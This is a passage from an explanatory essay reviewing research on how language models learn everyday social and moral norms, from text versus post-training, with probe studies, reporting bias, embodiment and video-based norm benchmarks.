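The test gives the models a large advantage over the participants. Participants gave their own ratings, while the models estimated the average rating, and the researchers scored both by their distance from the average. Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, instead considers the test "rigged in favor of humans", because the right answers are by definition what people typically say. An invented example with three participants shows why the models have the advantage.

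| Scenario | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating on a bus | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Singing in the park | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Laughing in church | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| **Average error** | **1.33** | **1.33** | **1.33** | | **1.00** |

The model is wrong about every scenario, but it scores better than all three people. Each person is exactly right once but loses two points whenever their own view differs from the group's. Ann may know that most people mind eating on buses less than she does, but nobody asked her to predict their views.

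In the real data, the standard error was 0.32 with 40 ratings, so individual ratings had a standard deviation of about $0.32 \times \sqrt{40}$, or 2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical participant was about 1.6 points from the average, while GPT-4.5 was 0.68 points from it.

A fairer comparison might be with a small panel of people whose ratings are averaged, since this also cancels out individual quirks. The expected distance between the average of $n$ people and the survey's average of 40 is roughly

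$$0.8 \times 2.02 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{40}}$$

where 2.02 is the standard deviation and 0.8 converts it to an average distance. This equals 0.68 when $n$ is between six and seven. By the same calculation, the other three models were about as accurate as panels of four or five. That is still useful to anyone who wants a quick estimate of American opinion, but it is a long way from understanding norms better than every American.

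Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared standard is, not their personal taste. This argument has some merit, since a person can enjoy belching and still rate it as inappropriate on a date. But the participants' ratings varied a lot, and we can't tell how much of the variation came from mistaken beliefs about the standard and how much from personal views or different ways of using the scale. Asking people to predict the average rating would help to separate these causes, but the researchers leave that test to future work.

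All four models had gone through post-training, so the experiment also can't establish the researchers' conclusion that the ability came from "linguistic data alone". BERT's results are closer to a test of text alone, but its scores were much cruder. Base models, such as those Alizadeh and colleagues tested, provide better evidence.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* extended the test to three models from 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and retested GPT-5. The models estimated the mean ratings of 150 scenarios in each of 90 societies, on a scale from -2.5 to 2.5. Within a society, their estimates correlated with the human means at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. This is somewhat lower than the correlations of about 0.91 to 0.95 in the American study, but the models could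 still tell fairly well which acts people find more acceptable.

The models did much worse against individuals. In the average society, GPT-5.4 came closer to the human averages than 46% of respondents did. The figure was 55% for GPT-5, 58% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the American study, GPT-5 had beaten 99% of participants. These results are weak, given that the models again had the advantage of estimating the average while people gave their own ratings.

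This is partly because the models exaggerated. Their estimates for a society were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the real averages, and were too harsh overall. If people rate a mildly rude act at -0.5 and a model estimates -1, the model has correctly identified the act as mildly rude but is still off by half a point. Errors of this kind don't affect correlations. The researchers caution against ranking the models by these figures, because some of them reasoned before answering and others didn't. All of the models had successors by the time the paper came out.

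Predicting how people respond to a violation seems to be harder than predicting how they rate it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), most of the proprietary models gave ratings of wrongness similar to people's, while the open models rated acts as more wrong. The open models also overestimated observers' anger by up to 27%, and the proprietary models overestimated contempt from strangers and casual acquaintances by up to 18%. The models expected people to intervene more often, whereas the human participants preferred restraint. A norm depends on people's disapproval, so a model that rates a smoker's offence correctly but expects everyone nearby to confront him has learned only part of the norm.

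### Which of the five predictions hold up?

These results, from different models, rating scales and sets of scenarios, support the prediction that models would be good at estimating how acceptable people find an ordinary act. That support doesn't depend on whether the models estimate this better than individual people do.

The evidence is mixed on whether models confuse cases in which a small change reverses the verdict. In a study where the same behaviour appears in fifteen situations, models explained more than 80% of the variance, which they could hardly have done if they often confused such cases. But several of the largest errors do fit this pattern. The models seem to have relied on what people usually think of reading or mumbling and missed how the situation changes it. Neither study was designed to test for this confusion, unlike experiments that reword a scenario slightly to change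 its meaning.

Ratings can't show how a model organises norms internally, because two models could give the same ratings for different reasons. The scenarios also give almost no information about anyone's intentions. "Reading in church" comes closest to involving intent, since participants apparently filled in what the person was reading and why.

The 2026 models estimated differences between societies at less than half their real size, which gives some support to the prediction that models would understate differences between communities. The American study couldn't test this prediction because its models estimated only a national average. An estimate of 5 for eating on a bus is equally accurate whether every participant chose 5 or half chose 1 and half chose 9.

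## Does this knowledge come from text or from later human feedback?

Most of this knowledge seems to come from text. Researchers find moral distinctions inside base models, before any training on human ratings, and these distinctions form early in training. Post-training affects the opinions a model expresses more than the distinctions it can draw.

The obvious test is to ask a base model and its post-trained version the same questions. Alizadeh and colleagues did this with everyday moral claims. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B did little better than guessing, and the chat version scored about 8 percentage points higher. But a base model only continues text, so it may fail because it doesn't recognise the task, even if it has the relevant knowledge. Researchers therefore also look inside the models and compare copies saved at different points in training.

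### Probes and checkpoints

As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a new list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some property off these numbers. It computes a score

$$s = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_n h_n + b$$

where $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the numbers in the hidden state. The probe learns the weights $w_1$ to $w_n$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples, so that $s$ is positive for "She betrayed the woman" and negative for "She greeted the woman". The researcher then tests it on new sentences. The model itself doesn't change. Together the weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and sentences that lie further along it get higher scores.

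If the probe works, the hidden states contain the information in an easily accessible form, but the model may still not use it. Similarly, a hospital's pharmacy records might let a researcher work out which patients smoke, even if no doctor has ever used them for this. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to alter its hidden states and see whether its answers change.

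A probe can also succeed by detecting particular words. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, fitted probes to 37 checkpoints (saved copies) from the early training of OLMo-2 1B, a small base model. Probes for pairs like *betrayed* and *greeted* passed 70% accuracy after 1,000 training steps and levelled off at about 95% by step 4,000. A classifier given only which words a sentence contains gets 86% on such pairs, so much of this early success could come from word recognition.

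In a harder set of pairs, the verdict depends on how words combine. For example, lying to one's parents to *humiliate* a younger brother is much worse than lying to them to *protect* him. Probes needed about 5,000 steps to reach 70% accuracy on these pairs. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on three types of such pairs and tested them on a fourth, which shared almost none of the key words. In the finished model, the probes reached 84.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for a classifier that saw only the words.

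Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral value from context. That may well be right, but the morally better version of a pair often contains the more pleasant word (*protect*, *safe*, *innocent*), and a model learns that such words are alike from their distribution in text alone. A probe could therefore do well on the fourth type by detecting pleasant words that were absent from its own training data. The rival classifier couldn't, because it can't relate new words to the ones it was trained on.

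Models with similar probe accuracy can also differ in other ways. Reblitz-Richardson trained an early checkpoint further on either fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or Darwin. Probe accuracy was 74% or 75% each time, but when random noise was added to the hidden states, the probes failed soonest in the model trained on bare statements. The gap between statements and fables only just reached statistical significance after a correction for the size of the numbers involved. The model trained on Darwin did about as well as the one trained on fables, so repetition may have made the probes fail sooner, and there is little sign that stories helped.

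### What base models contain before any feedback

In moral psychology, moral foundations theory holds that people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these concerns in seven base models and their post-trained versions. For each concern, they averaged a model's hidden states over about 200 one-sentence scenarios and subtracted the average for scenarios that broke only a social convention, which gave a direction for that concern. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about care lay further along the care direction than non-moral posts.

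All seven base models separated the two groups of posts on all five concerns, but the test was easy to pass. The distances between the groups ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 times the typical spread within a group. At the low end, if one post is picked at random from each group, the one that should score higher does so only a little more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even in the model with the clearest separation, the average was 66%. The researchers also reported the best layer for each concern, counting only layers where the difference had the expected sign, and a search like that will find some separation by chance. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the difference had the wrong sign in a third of the layers.

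The test was demanding, though, because directions built from tidy, invented sentences had to work on messy Reddit posts. Yu and colleagues also added individual directions to the models' hidden states. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the model's answers to a questionnaire about that concern shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. So these directions can affect answers, but this doesn't establish that a model relies on them without this intervention.

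OLMo-3 offers better evidence on timing because its developers released checkpoints from both pretraining and post-training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed a moral "subspace" through 25 of these checkpoints. The subspace consists of three directions that separate moral from neutral text in three different collections. The study measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The subspace's similarity to its fully trained form was already 0.869 after 1,000 steps and reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses, then turned the subspace by about 40 degrees, lowering the similarity to 0.757. Later training on preferences and rewards did not move it further. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands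 of dimensions have a cosine close to 0, so the fine-tuned model kept most of what pretraining had built.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the training data of the larger model OLMo-2-32B for documents that match its moral reasoning. Most of the matches came from pretraining, though the share from later stages was larger when the model reasoned in languages other than English. This is weak evidence by itself, because pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's training text and so would supply most of the matches in any case. A document can also resemble an answer without having caused it.

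None of these base models is completely free of human feedback, because web pages collected in recent years contain answers written by chatbots already trained on human ratings. Those pages are unlikely to explain distinctions that form within the first few thousand training steps, unless they made up a large part of the text.

### Drawing out judgements without human labels

A base model that contains moral distinctions should be able to give moral judgements if someone asks in the right way. Alizadeh and colleagues used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which starts by labelling a handful of claims as true or false at random. It then repeatedly proposes a label for another claim, or a new label for an old one, and resolves contradictions, such as A being better than B and B better than A. It usually keeps a change only if it makes the whole set of labels easier for the model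 to predict from one another. Suppose "It's rude to smoke over someone's dinner" is labelled true and "It's fine to blow smoke at a baby" is labelled false. The model will then predict "true" much more easily than "false" for "It's considerate to smoke outside".

Besides the Norm Bank claims, on which every model reached at least 81%, the researchers used ETHICS, a collection of scenarios with crowdsourced labels. Accuracy on ETHICS varied a lot by type of question. On everyday right and wrong, it rose from 65% when they asked Llama-3.1-8B directly to 86% with the method, and from 67% to 96% for another base model, Mistral-7B. On questions of justice and duty, Llama-3.1-8B improved from about 58% to 80%. Accuracy was lowest on the "utilitarian" questions, where it rose only from 52% to 60%. These ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, for instance a game of hide and seek that leaves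 a little brother giggling or one that tires him out for a nap. They test guesses about enjoyment more than norms, so the low score is weak evidence about what models know of right and wrong.

On statements about the rights of different groups, the method made errors in 4.1% of cases. Asking directly produced errors in 11.97% of cases for the base models and 9.85% for the chat models. Even if some of these "errors" correctly describe the world, ordinary post-training improved the answers less than a better way of asking did.

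Alizadeh and colleagues mention the objection that, in methods of this type, labels can be consistent without following the distinction the researcher wants. For example, labels based on whether a claim mentions a child would never contradict each other. Requiring labels to predict one another reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Here we know that the method found something close to morality because people had already labelled the same claims. Nobody could make that check on a question people had never judged. Both sets of claims also date from 2021 or earlier, so the models may have read some of the answers during pretraining. That would still be learning from text, but it would make the scores a poorer guide to how well models judge new cases.

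### How do models organise what they have learned?

Moral foundations theory also predicts that the concerns fall into two groups. Care, fairness and, in some versions of the theory, liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of the six concerns on OLMo-2 1B and compared their directions. The average cosine was 0.26, or about 75 degrees. Six non-moral properties, including tense, topic and grammaticality, gave an average of 0.013, almost exactly a right angle. The model therefore has distinct moral directions that share a common part. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, so the experiment doesn't show whether the common part is morality or emotional charge.

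The predicted split didn't appear. The test was weak because six concerns can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a perfect match would have had a one in ten chance of occurring by luck. Even so, the predicted division ranked no higher than fourth of the ten at any layer. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in opposite groups. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the statistics of the training text, since people write about both as protecting something vulnerable. This is a plausible guess, but the study infers it from the directions rather than from any count of how people write.

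Yu and colleagues didn't find the predicted split either. In their 14 models, loyalty and authority nearly merged, and in 12 of them fairness lay closer to authority than to care. But care and sanctity were separate from the other concerns and usually from each other, whereas Reblitz-Richardson found those two together. The two studies used different models, sentences and measures, any of which may explain the disagreement. Surveys in different countries don't consistently produce the predicted split either, so its absence doesn't necessarily distinguish models from people.

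Probes are trained to find whatever categories the researcher supplies. Using labels, Reblitz-Richardson's probes identified each concern almost perfectly. But when a program grouped the hidden states of moral sentences in the larger OLMo-2 7B without labels, its groups hardly matched the six concerns, scoring at most 0.032 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Care and loyalty can be distinguished in the model's hidden states, but the theory's categories are not the main way those states differ.

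Models also mix moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. *Value Entanglement* (2026) scored sentences along a model's directions for moral, grammatical and economic value, and found that the moral scores were correlated with the other two. We might expect this from a model that learns the word *good* from the words around it, since people write of good deeds, good grammar and good prices. Base models showed the correlations too, so post-training can't have created them all, but it did change some of them a great deal. In Mistral-Small 24B, the correlation differed by more than 1 between the base and post-trained versions, so it must have been positive in one and negative in the other.

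### Moral judgement or judgement in general?

A part of a model that responds to "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" could be responding to the moral content, to someone's conduct being judged, or just to the word *morally*. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, separated these possibilities in 14 models, half of them base models. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or two, and kept 227 pairs after five people rated which version was better and by what standard.

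| Standard | Situation | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | A child is crying at a playground | Comforting the child | Mocking the child |
| Prudence | A first camping trip is coming up | Inspecting the tent | Forgetting the tent |
| Etiquette | A guest arrives at a party | Greeting the host | Avoiding the host |

Other pairs concerned taste, evidence, or things that are good or bad without anyone being to blame, such as a harvest.

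The researchers studied attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. They ran a model on the worse version of a phrase but copied in one head's output from the better version. If the model's verdict became more favourable, that head helps produce the verdict. They had already picked out ten such heads in each model using an earlier set of moral phrases. On the new pairs, these "moral" heads had about the same share of the total effect for morality as for the other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is".

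Removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from ETHICS by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. But the heads seem to handle good and bad in a very broad sense. Without the word *morally*, they accounted for as large a share of the difference between winning and losing a village raffle, where nobody has broken any norm, as they did for etiquette and prudence.

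Liga and colleagues also examined "features", which are patterns that a separate program extracts from the hidden states. The features that had looked moral mostly responded to the word *morally*. They responded to a phrase about a harvest that ended in "is morally" at least 70% as strongly as to a moral phrase, and barely responded to moral phrases without the word. Tests with only moral prompts would have made them look like detectors of moral content.

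Yet the models can identify which standard is at stake. Asked to complete "is a matter of", they favoured the raters' standard 81% to 92% of the time, where guessing among five would give 20%. A probe on the output of the ten heads could also identify the standard 83% of the time, and did equally well on ten random heads. But the models' verdicts barely depend on this information. In seven of eight smaller models, removing the direction that carries it weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% and affected other verdicts less or not at all.

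Liga and colleagues found the same broad arrangement in all 14 models, which came from three families, with shared machinery for all kinds of verdict and separate information about the standard. This counts against the strongest form of the prediction that text does not fully determine a model's internal organisation, as Burling had argued of kinship terms. If training picked among the possible arrangements at random, the models should differ widely. The text need not be what makes them converge, however, since they all have similar designs and learn in the same way.

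The prediction does better on finer details, since how care relates to sanctity, or morality to grammar, varies with the model and perhaps with the method. Researchers describing a model also face a version of Burling's problem, because the same ten heads seemed specific to moral judgment until someone tested them on raffles. Unlike an analyst with a list of words, though, these researchers can remove a component and see what happens. A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would be to train several models on identical text from different random starting points and compare how they organise norms.

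### What post-training changes

Post-training mostly adjusts what is already inside the models, and the adjustments vary by developer. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, post-training made care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral-7B, but made all five moral concerns less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. It also made the Llama models more consistent across layers. The share of layers where a direction had the wrong sign fell from 33% to 4% in the smaller model and from 25% to 3% in the larger. Liga and colleagues found that the attention heads' effects on moral verdicts were distributed similarly before and after post-training, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 in six of seven pairs of models and 0.78 in the seventh. However, they gave the post-trained models plain text without the usual chat format, so the differences might be larger when people chat with the models.

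The opinions that models express change much more easily. *Value Drifts* tracked models' positions on 550 questions during post-training. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions. Training on preferred and rejected responses usually changed the model's positions less, because the two responses in a typical pair express much the same values. This training could also shift the model's position when the researchers built pairs that disagreed sharply.

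Human feedback has a weak effect in such experiments partly because of which answers raters are given to compare. If both answers to a question about smoking near a pram oppose it, choosing the more polite one teaches the model about politeness but not about whether smoking there is acceptable.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on controlled mixtures of survey answers from two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, using questions on which the groups mostly give different answers. The models exaggerated the mixture. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, a model typically sided with Democrats on more than 70% of those questions. It also leaned the same way on questions not covered in training. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration, but not the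 leaning on those other questions.

Whether a model's lean could be undone depended on the training method. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of examples brought the model back to the middle wherever it had started. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers barely moved it, unless the new examples clearly favoured the other side. Some sequences that included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own sampled answers, couldn't restore balance with any mixture. A developer who wants an even-handed assistant therefore has to watch the early fine-tuning data, since balanced feedback afterwards may not correct a lean.

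## Which norms does written text fail to record?

Models seem to learn most of what they know about norms from text, so they are likely to miss norms that people rarely write down. People leave out norms that everybody takes for granted, and they struggle to put others into words, such as how firmly to shake hands. Models are also likely to miss the norms of some communities, because those communities write little or because developers collect little of what they write.

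### What goes without saying

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen or are true and how often people write about them. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) demonstrated it with counts from about a trillion words of web text. People breathe far more often than they murder, but *murdered* appeared 2.8 million times and *breathed* only 725,000 times. *Hugged* appeared 610,000 times. People mentioned their eyes nearly 400 times as often as their spleens, and *was late* appeared about fifteen times as often as *was on time*.

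One explanation comes from Grice, who held that speakers should be as informative as their listeners need and no more. Nobody reports that a man they met had two legs, but they might well mention that he had one. People also prefer to write about what interests them. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

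A norm often gets into writing because somebody broke it. As a rough model, the expected number of mentions is

$$\text{mentions} = N \times b \times c$$

where $N$ is the number of opportunities to break the norm, $b$ is the share of opportunities in which somebody does, and $c$ is the chance that anyone writes about a breach. The table applies this to two norms, with invented numbers.

| Norm | Opportunities | Share breached | Chance of written comment | Mentions |
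|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't jump the queue | 1,000,000 | 5% | 2% | 1,000 |
| Don't bite strangers | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100% | 1 |

A learner that judged how serious an offence is by the number of complaints would conclude that queue-jumping is far worse than biting. The counts also understate how much more often people jump queues than bite. In this example, queue-jumping is 50,000 times as common as biting but appears in text only 1,000 times as often, because people write about every bite and only one queue-jumper in fifty.

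The learner can do much better by looking at how people react. Reports of queue-jumping mention tutting and sarcastic remarks, while the report of the bite mentions the police and a tetanus injection. Suppose a reader scores each reaction from 0 to 10, and gives the typical reaction to queue-jumping a 3 and the reaction to the bite a 10. Adding up the scores still makes queue-jumping look worse, by 3,000 to 10. Averaging the scores for each offence correctly ranks the bite as worse, because an average doesn't depend on how many breaches people reported. Language models don't explicitly calculate such averages, but predicting what comes after "He bit a stranger on the train and" requires much the same information.

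One report of biting is weak evidence, but a model can also generalise from punching, scratching and spitting, which people report more often. Distributional learners should be good at generalising between similar acts. Fiction also helps because characters in novels break norms that almost nobody breaks in life, although a model that relied on vampire stories would be misled about why people bite.

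A bigger problem with averaging is that people don't choose which breaches to write about at random. Suppose that 90% of queue-jumpers are absent-minded and provoke a reaction of 2, while 10% are brazen and provoke an 8. Suppose also that people describe 1% of the absent-minded cases in writing and 11% of the brazen ones, which still makes 2% overall. The 50,000 breaches lead to 450 reports of absent-minded queue-jumpers and 550 of brazen ones. The average reaction in the text is therefore 5.3, although the average across all the breaches is 2.6.

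Real models err in this direction. The models that rated everyday acts for 90 societies were too harsh overall, and those in *Beyond Right and Wrong* expected people to intervene more often than the human participants did. Selective reporting could produce both errors, because people rarely write about the times they saw a violation and did nothing. Post-training could also produce them, and neither study can separate the two explanations. Selective reporting may also explain why several models gave low ratings to reading in church. People are more likely to write about a man who read a thriller during the sermon than about a congregation reading hymns.

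In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi tested earlier language models on actions, outcomes and properties in general. The models' ability to generalise helped them estimate how plausible common but unspoken things are. But they tended to overestimate very rare things, which amplified the bias they had picked up from their training text.

### How unspoken norms leak into writing

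People often reveal what they expected without stating it. Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentence that do this. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses tend to break.

The same constructions also reveal norms. "He left without saying goodbye" implies that people normally say goodbye, and "She didn't even knock" implies that they normally knock. "I forgot to bring a present" implies that guests bring presents, even though the writer isn't complaining about anybody. A model predicts text better if it learns what plausibly follows *without* or *didn't even*, so ordinary training should teach it many of these expectations.

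The learner can't tell from grammar alone whether it has found a norm or a habit. "He went out without his umbrella" has the same form as "He went out without his trousers". To work out which one describes a broken norm, the learner again has to read on to see how people reacted.

The norms most likely to go unrecorded are those that people rarely break and wouldn't bother to mention if somebody did. Gordon and Van Durme observe that even unusual facts go unreported if they are trivial. For example, most people know roughly how long they may look at a stranger on a train. Someone who looks half a second too long makes the stranger slightly uncomfortable, and neither of them is likely to write about it.

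### How often do people mention right and wrong?

People overestimate how much they talk about morality. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) asked 581 people how much of their daily conversation touches on morality, and the average estimate was 21.5%. They then used recordings from 542 other people in the United States, whose phones had captured snippets of sound at intervals through the day. Research assistants read all 50,961 transcripts and found moral content in 4.7%. A computer analysis of Facebook posts found moral content in 2.2%.

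Part of this gap probably arises because the participants estimated the share of their conversations that touch on morality, whereas the assistants coded snippets. A half-hour conversation with one remark about a cheating brother-in-law touches on morality, but most snippets from it would not. The assistants' definition was fairly broad, though, and included a remark that something looked disgusting, which they classed as being about degradation.

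Even 2% of a language model's training text can be a lot of text. If 2% of Llama 3.1's 15 trillion training tokens had moral content, that would be 300 billion tokens. Which concerns people mention probably matters more than how rarely they mention them.

Some moral concerns are much easier to detect in people's writing than others. *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (2021) compared 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 people with their answers to a questionnaire about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The posts accounted for 21% of the variation in how much people cared about purity, but only 4% for fairness. This may be because people who care about purity often post about religion, whereas almost everyone complains about unfairness.

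This is less of a problem for learning a shared norm than for learning who holds it. A model could learn from these posts that people object to cheating, even if it couldn't identify the users who object most. But if one community gives unusual weight to fairness, its everyday posts may not make this obvious.

The pattern might not hold everywhere. In a related analysis in *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language*, Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2020) used a dictionary of moral words to study Facebook users' language. Users who wrote more about virtues tended to value care and purity more, and those who wrote more about vices tended to value authority less. By contrast, *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use* (Matsuo, Du and Sasahara, 2021) found that concern about fairness did predict how people used moral language on Japanese Twitter. The country,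 the platform or the method could explain the difference.

Text is a better source for injunctive norms than for descriptive ones, because people's accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable. Participants in Atari and colleagues' study described their conversations as containing more than four times as much morality as the recordings did, though they had no obvious reason to lie. In an earlier study that prompted people repeatedly over several days, participants reported something moral or immoral in 28.9% of episodes. A model that learned about daily life from such reports would overestimate how often morality comes up. It could still learn what people approve of. For example, the drivers in Cialdini's car park could have taught it that littering is wrong, but not how often they littered.

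### Norms that depend on bodies

Most people can tell when a handshake has gone on too long, but few could say how many seconds that is. An etiquette guide may recommend a firm grip, but that doesn't help much unless the reader already knows roughly how firmly other people grip. Norms about touch, distance and tone of voice raise the same problem.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much knowledge of this kind models have. The researchers compared four models of the 2023 generation with people who had rated about 4,442 words. Some ratings, such as how good or bad or how exciting a thing is, did not ask about the body directly. Others asked how much people experience the thing through each sense, or by moving a part of the body such as the hand or torso. The researchers then checked whether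 each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The table shows how many ratings met this standard.

| Type of rating | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor (7 ratings) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6 ratings) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5 ratings) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rating most relevant to norms is how good or bad people consider a thing. GPT-3.5, which was pretrained only on text, gave ratings that correlated with the average human ratings at 0.90, close to GPT-4's 0.93. A model can apparently learn what people like and dislike without learning much about how those things feel or how people move. This is consistent with models' good predictions of everyday norms, few of which require detailed knowledge of the body. For example, a person can judge whether belching in a library is acceptable without knowing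 how belching feels.

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models did worst on movement. People may seldom describe movements in writing, which would be reporting bias again, or knowledge of movement may depend more heavily on having a body. More detailed writing about movement would help if reporting bias is the main reason, but it may not help much if the main reason is the lack of a body.

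GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, and they improved most over their text-only counterparts on the ratings most related to sight. How strongly a rating relates to sight explained 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 26% between PaLM and Gemini. This suggests that images helped, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images may not have been essential.

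### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind offer another test of how far language can replace experience. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which people born blind or partially sighted understood and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Those who have never seen colour can't have learned this by sight or touch, so language must have taught them much of it. A person born blind can know that wedding guests in many countries shouldn't wear white, and can explain that doing so would upstage the bride.

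This is good evidence that language can convey norms about things a learner has never perceived. It is weaker evidence about what text alone can convey, because blind people also talk with others, who correct their mistakes and answer their questions. They also know from experience what it is like to be embarrassed at a social event such as a wedding, and they have other senses. Xu and colleagues note that touch and internal sensations carry some of the same information as sight.

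Colour may also be an unusually favourable case, because people say a great deal about what colours mean and who should wear them. They say much less about how far to lean towards someone who is whispering. A text-only learner could therefore master the dress code at a wedding and still not know how to stand in the receiving line.

### Knowledge that models don't volunteer

A model can also have knowledge of people's experience but make little use of it. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that each noun brings to mind. They sorted the answers into senses and movement, feelings, social situations, and mere associations between words, then compared the results with those of an earlier German study in which people did the same task.

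The models gave word associations more often than people did, and mentioned feelings less often. Across the nouns, the best model's mix of answers correlated with people's at about 0.37. The researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. A second experiment with different words and participants gave 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

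The human ceilings compare the averages of two groups, which makes the gap look larger than it would for one person. A single participant's four answers would presumably match the group much less well. But this doesn't explain why the models resemble one another, or why they all mention feelings less.

The same models did much better when the researchers asked them directly how strongly 751 nouns relate to emotion, morality, touch and eleven other dimensions. The best model correlated with people at 0.76, against a ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better on this task. The models can judge how strongly a word relates to feelings, but they mention feelings less often when they answer freely. Chlapanis and colleagues attribute this to training on prediction from linguistic context, and doubt that more text will fix it. Post-training could also be partly responsible, because developers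 train assistants to give informative answers, which may discourage them from mentioning how a thing feels.

Learning about norms from text alone could affect a model's advice more than its judgement. If asked what *hospitality* brings to mind, a model might answer *guest*, *welcome* and *generosity*, while a person might remember standing alone at a party with an empty glass. Both could correctly rate ignoring a guest as rude, but the person seems more likely to notice a guest whose glass is empty.

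### From descriptions to scenes

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can apply norms to situations that nobody has described to them. It has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos filmed from a participant's point of view. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Keeping away is safer, but a good companion would help, and the best of the five options is to get to dry ground first. A model's answer counted as correct only if it chose both the best action and the best justification.

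People got 92.4% of the questions right, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 53.7%. The researchers also tested models with a written description of the scene instead of the video, or with only the question.

| Model | Question only | Written description | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
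| DeepSeek R1 | 16.1% | 36.5% | not tested |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | not tested |

A model that always picked the same option could have scored 25.3%. The scores for the question alone are low by design, because the researchers removed questions that models could answer without seeing the scene.

The experiment doesn't establish Rezaei and colleagues' conclusion that language is fundamentally limited in capturing such things as spatial relationships and visible emotions. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the descriptions, and it may well have left out what mattered, since it got most of the questions wrong when it had the video. Even so, o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, did slightly better with these descriptions than GPT-4o did with the video. When the researchers examined the models' errors on 100 questions, they attributed fewer than a quarter to faulty perception and more than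 70% to faulty reasoning about norms, which a clearer view wouldn't necessarily fix.

The human score is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers rejected 58% of their initial material, partly to get questions that people agree on. Real situations of this sort often divide people.

Newer models still have trouble applying norms to scenes. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro images of 550 simulated scenes and asked them to plan an everyday task in each, such as getting to the other side of a road. The model could complete each task by following a norm or by breaking it, and the instructions didn't mention the norm. The plans followed the norm only 24.7% of the time. The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro several kinds of help.

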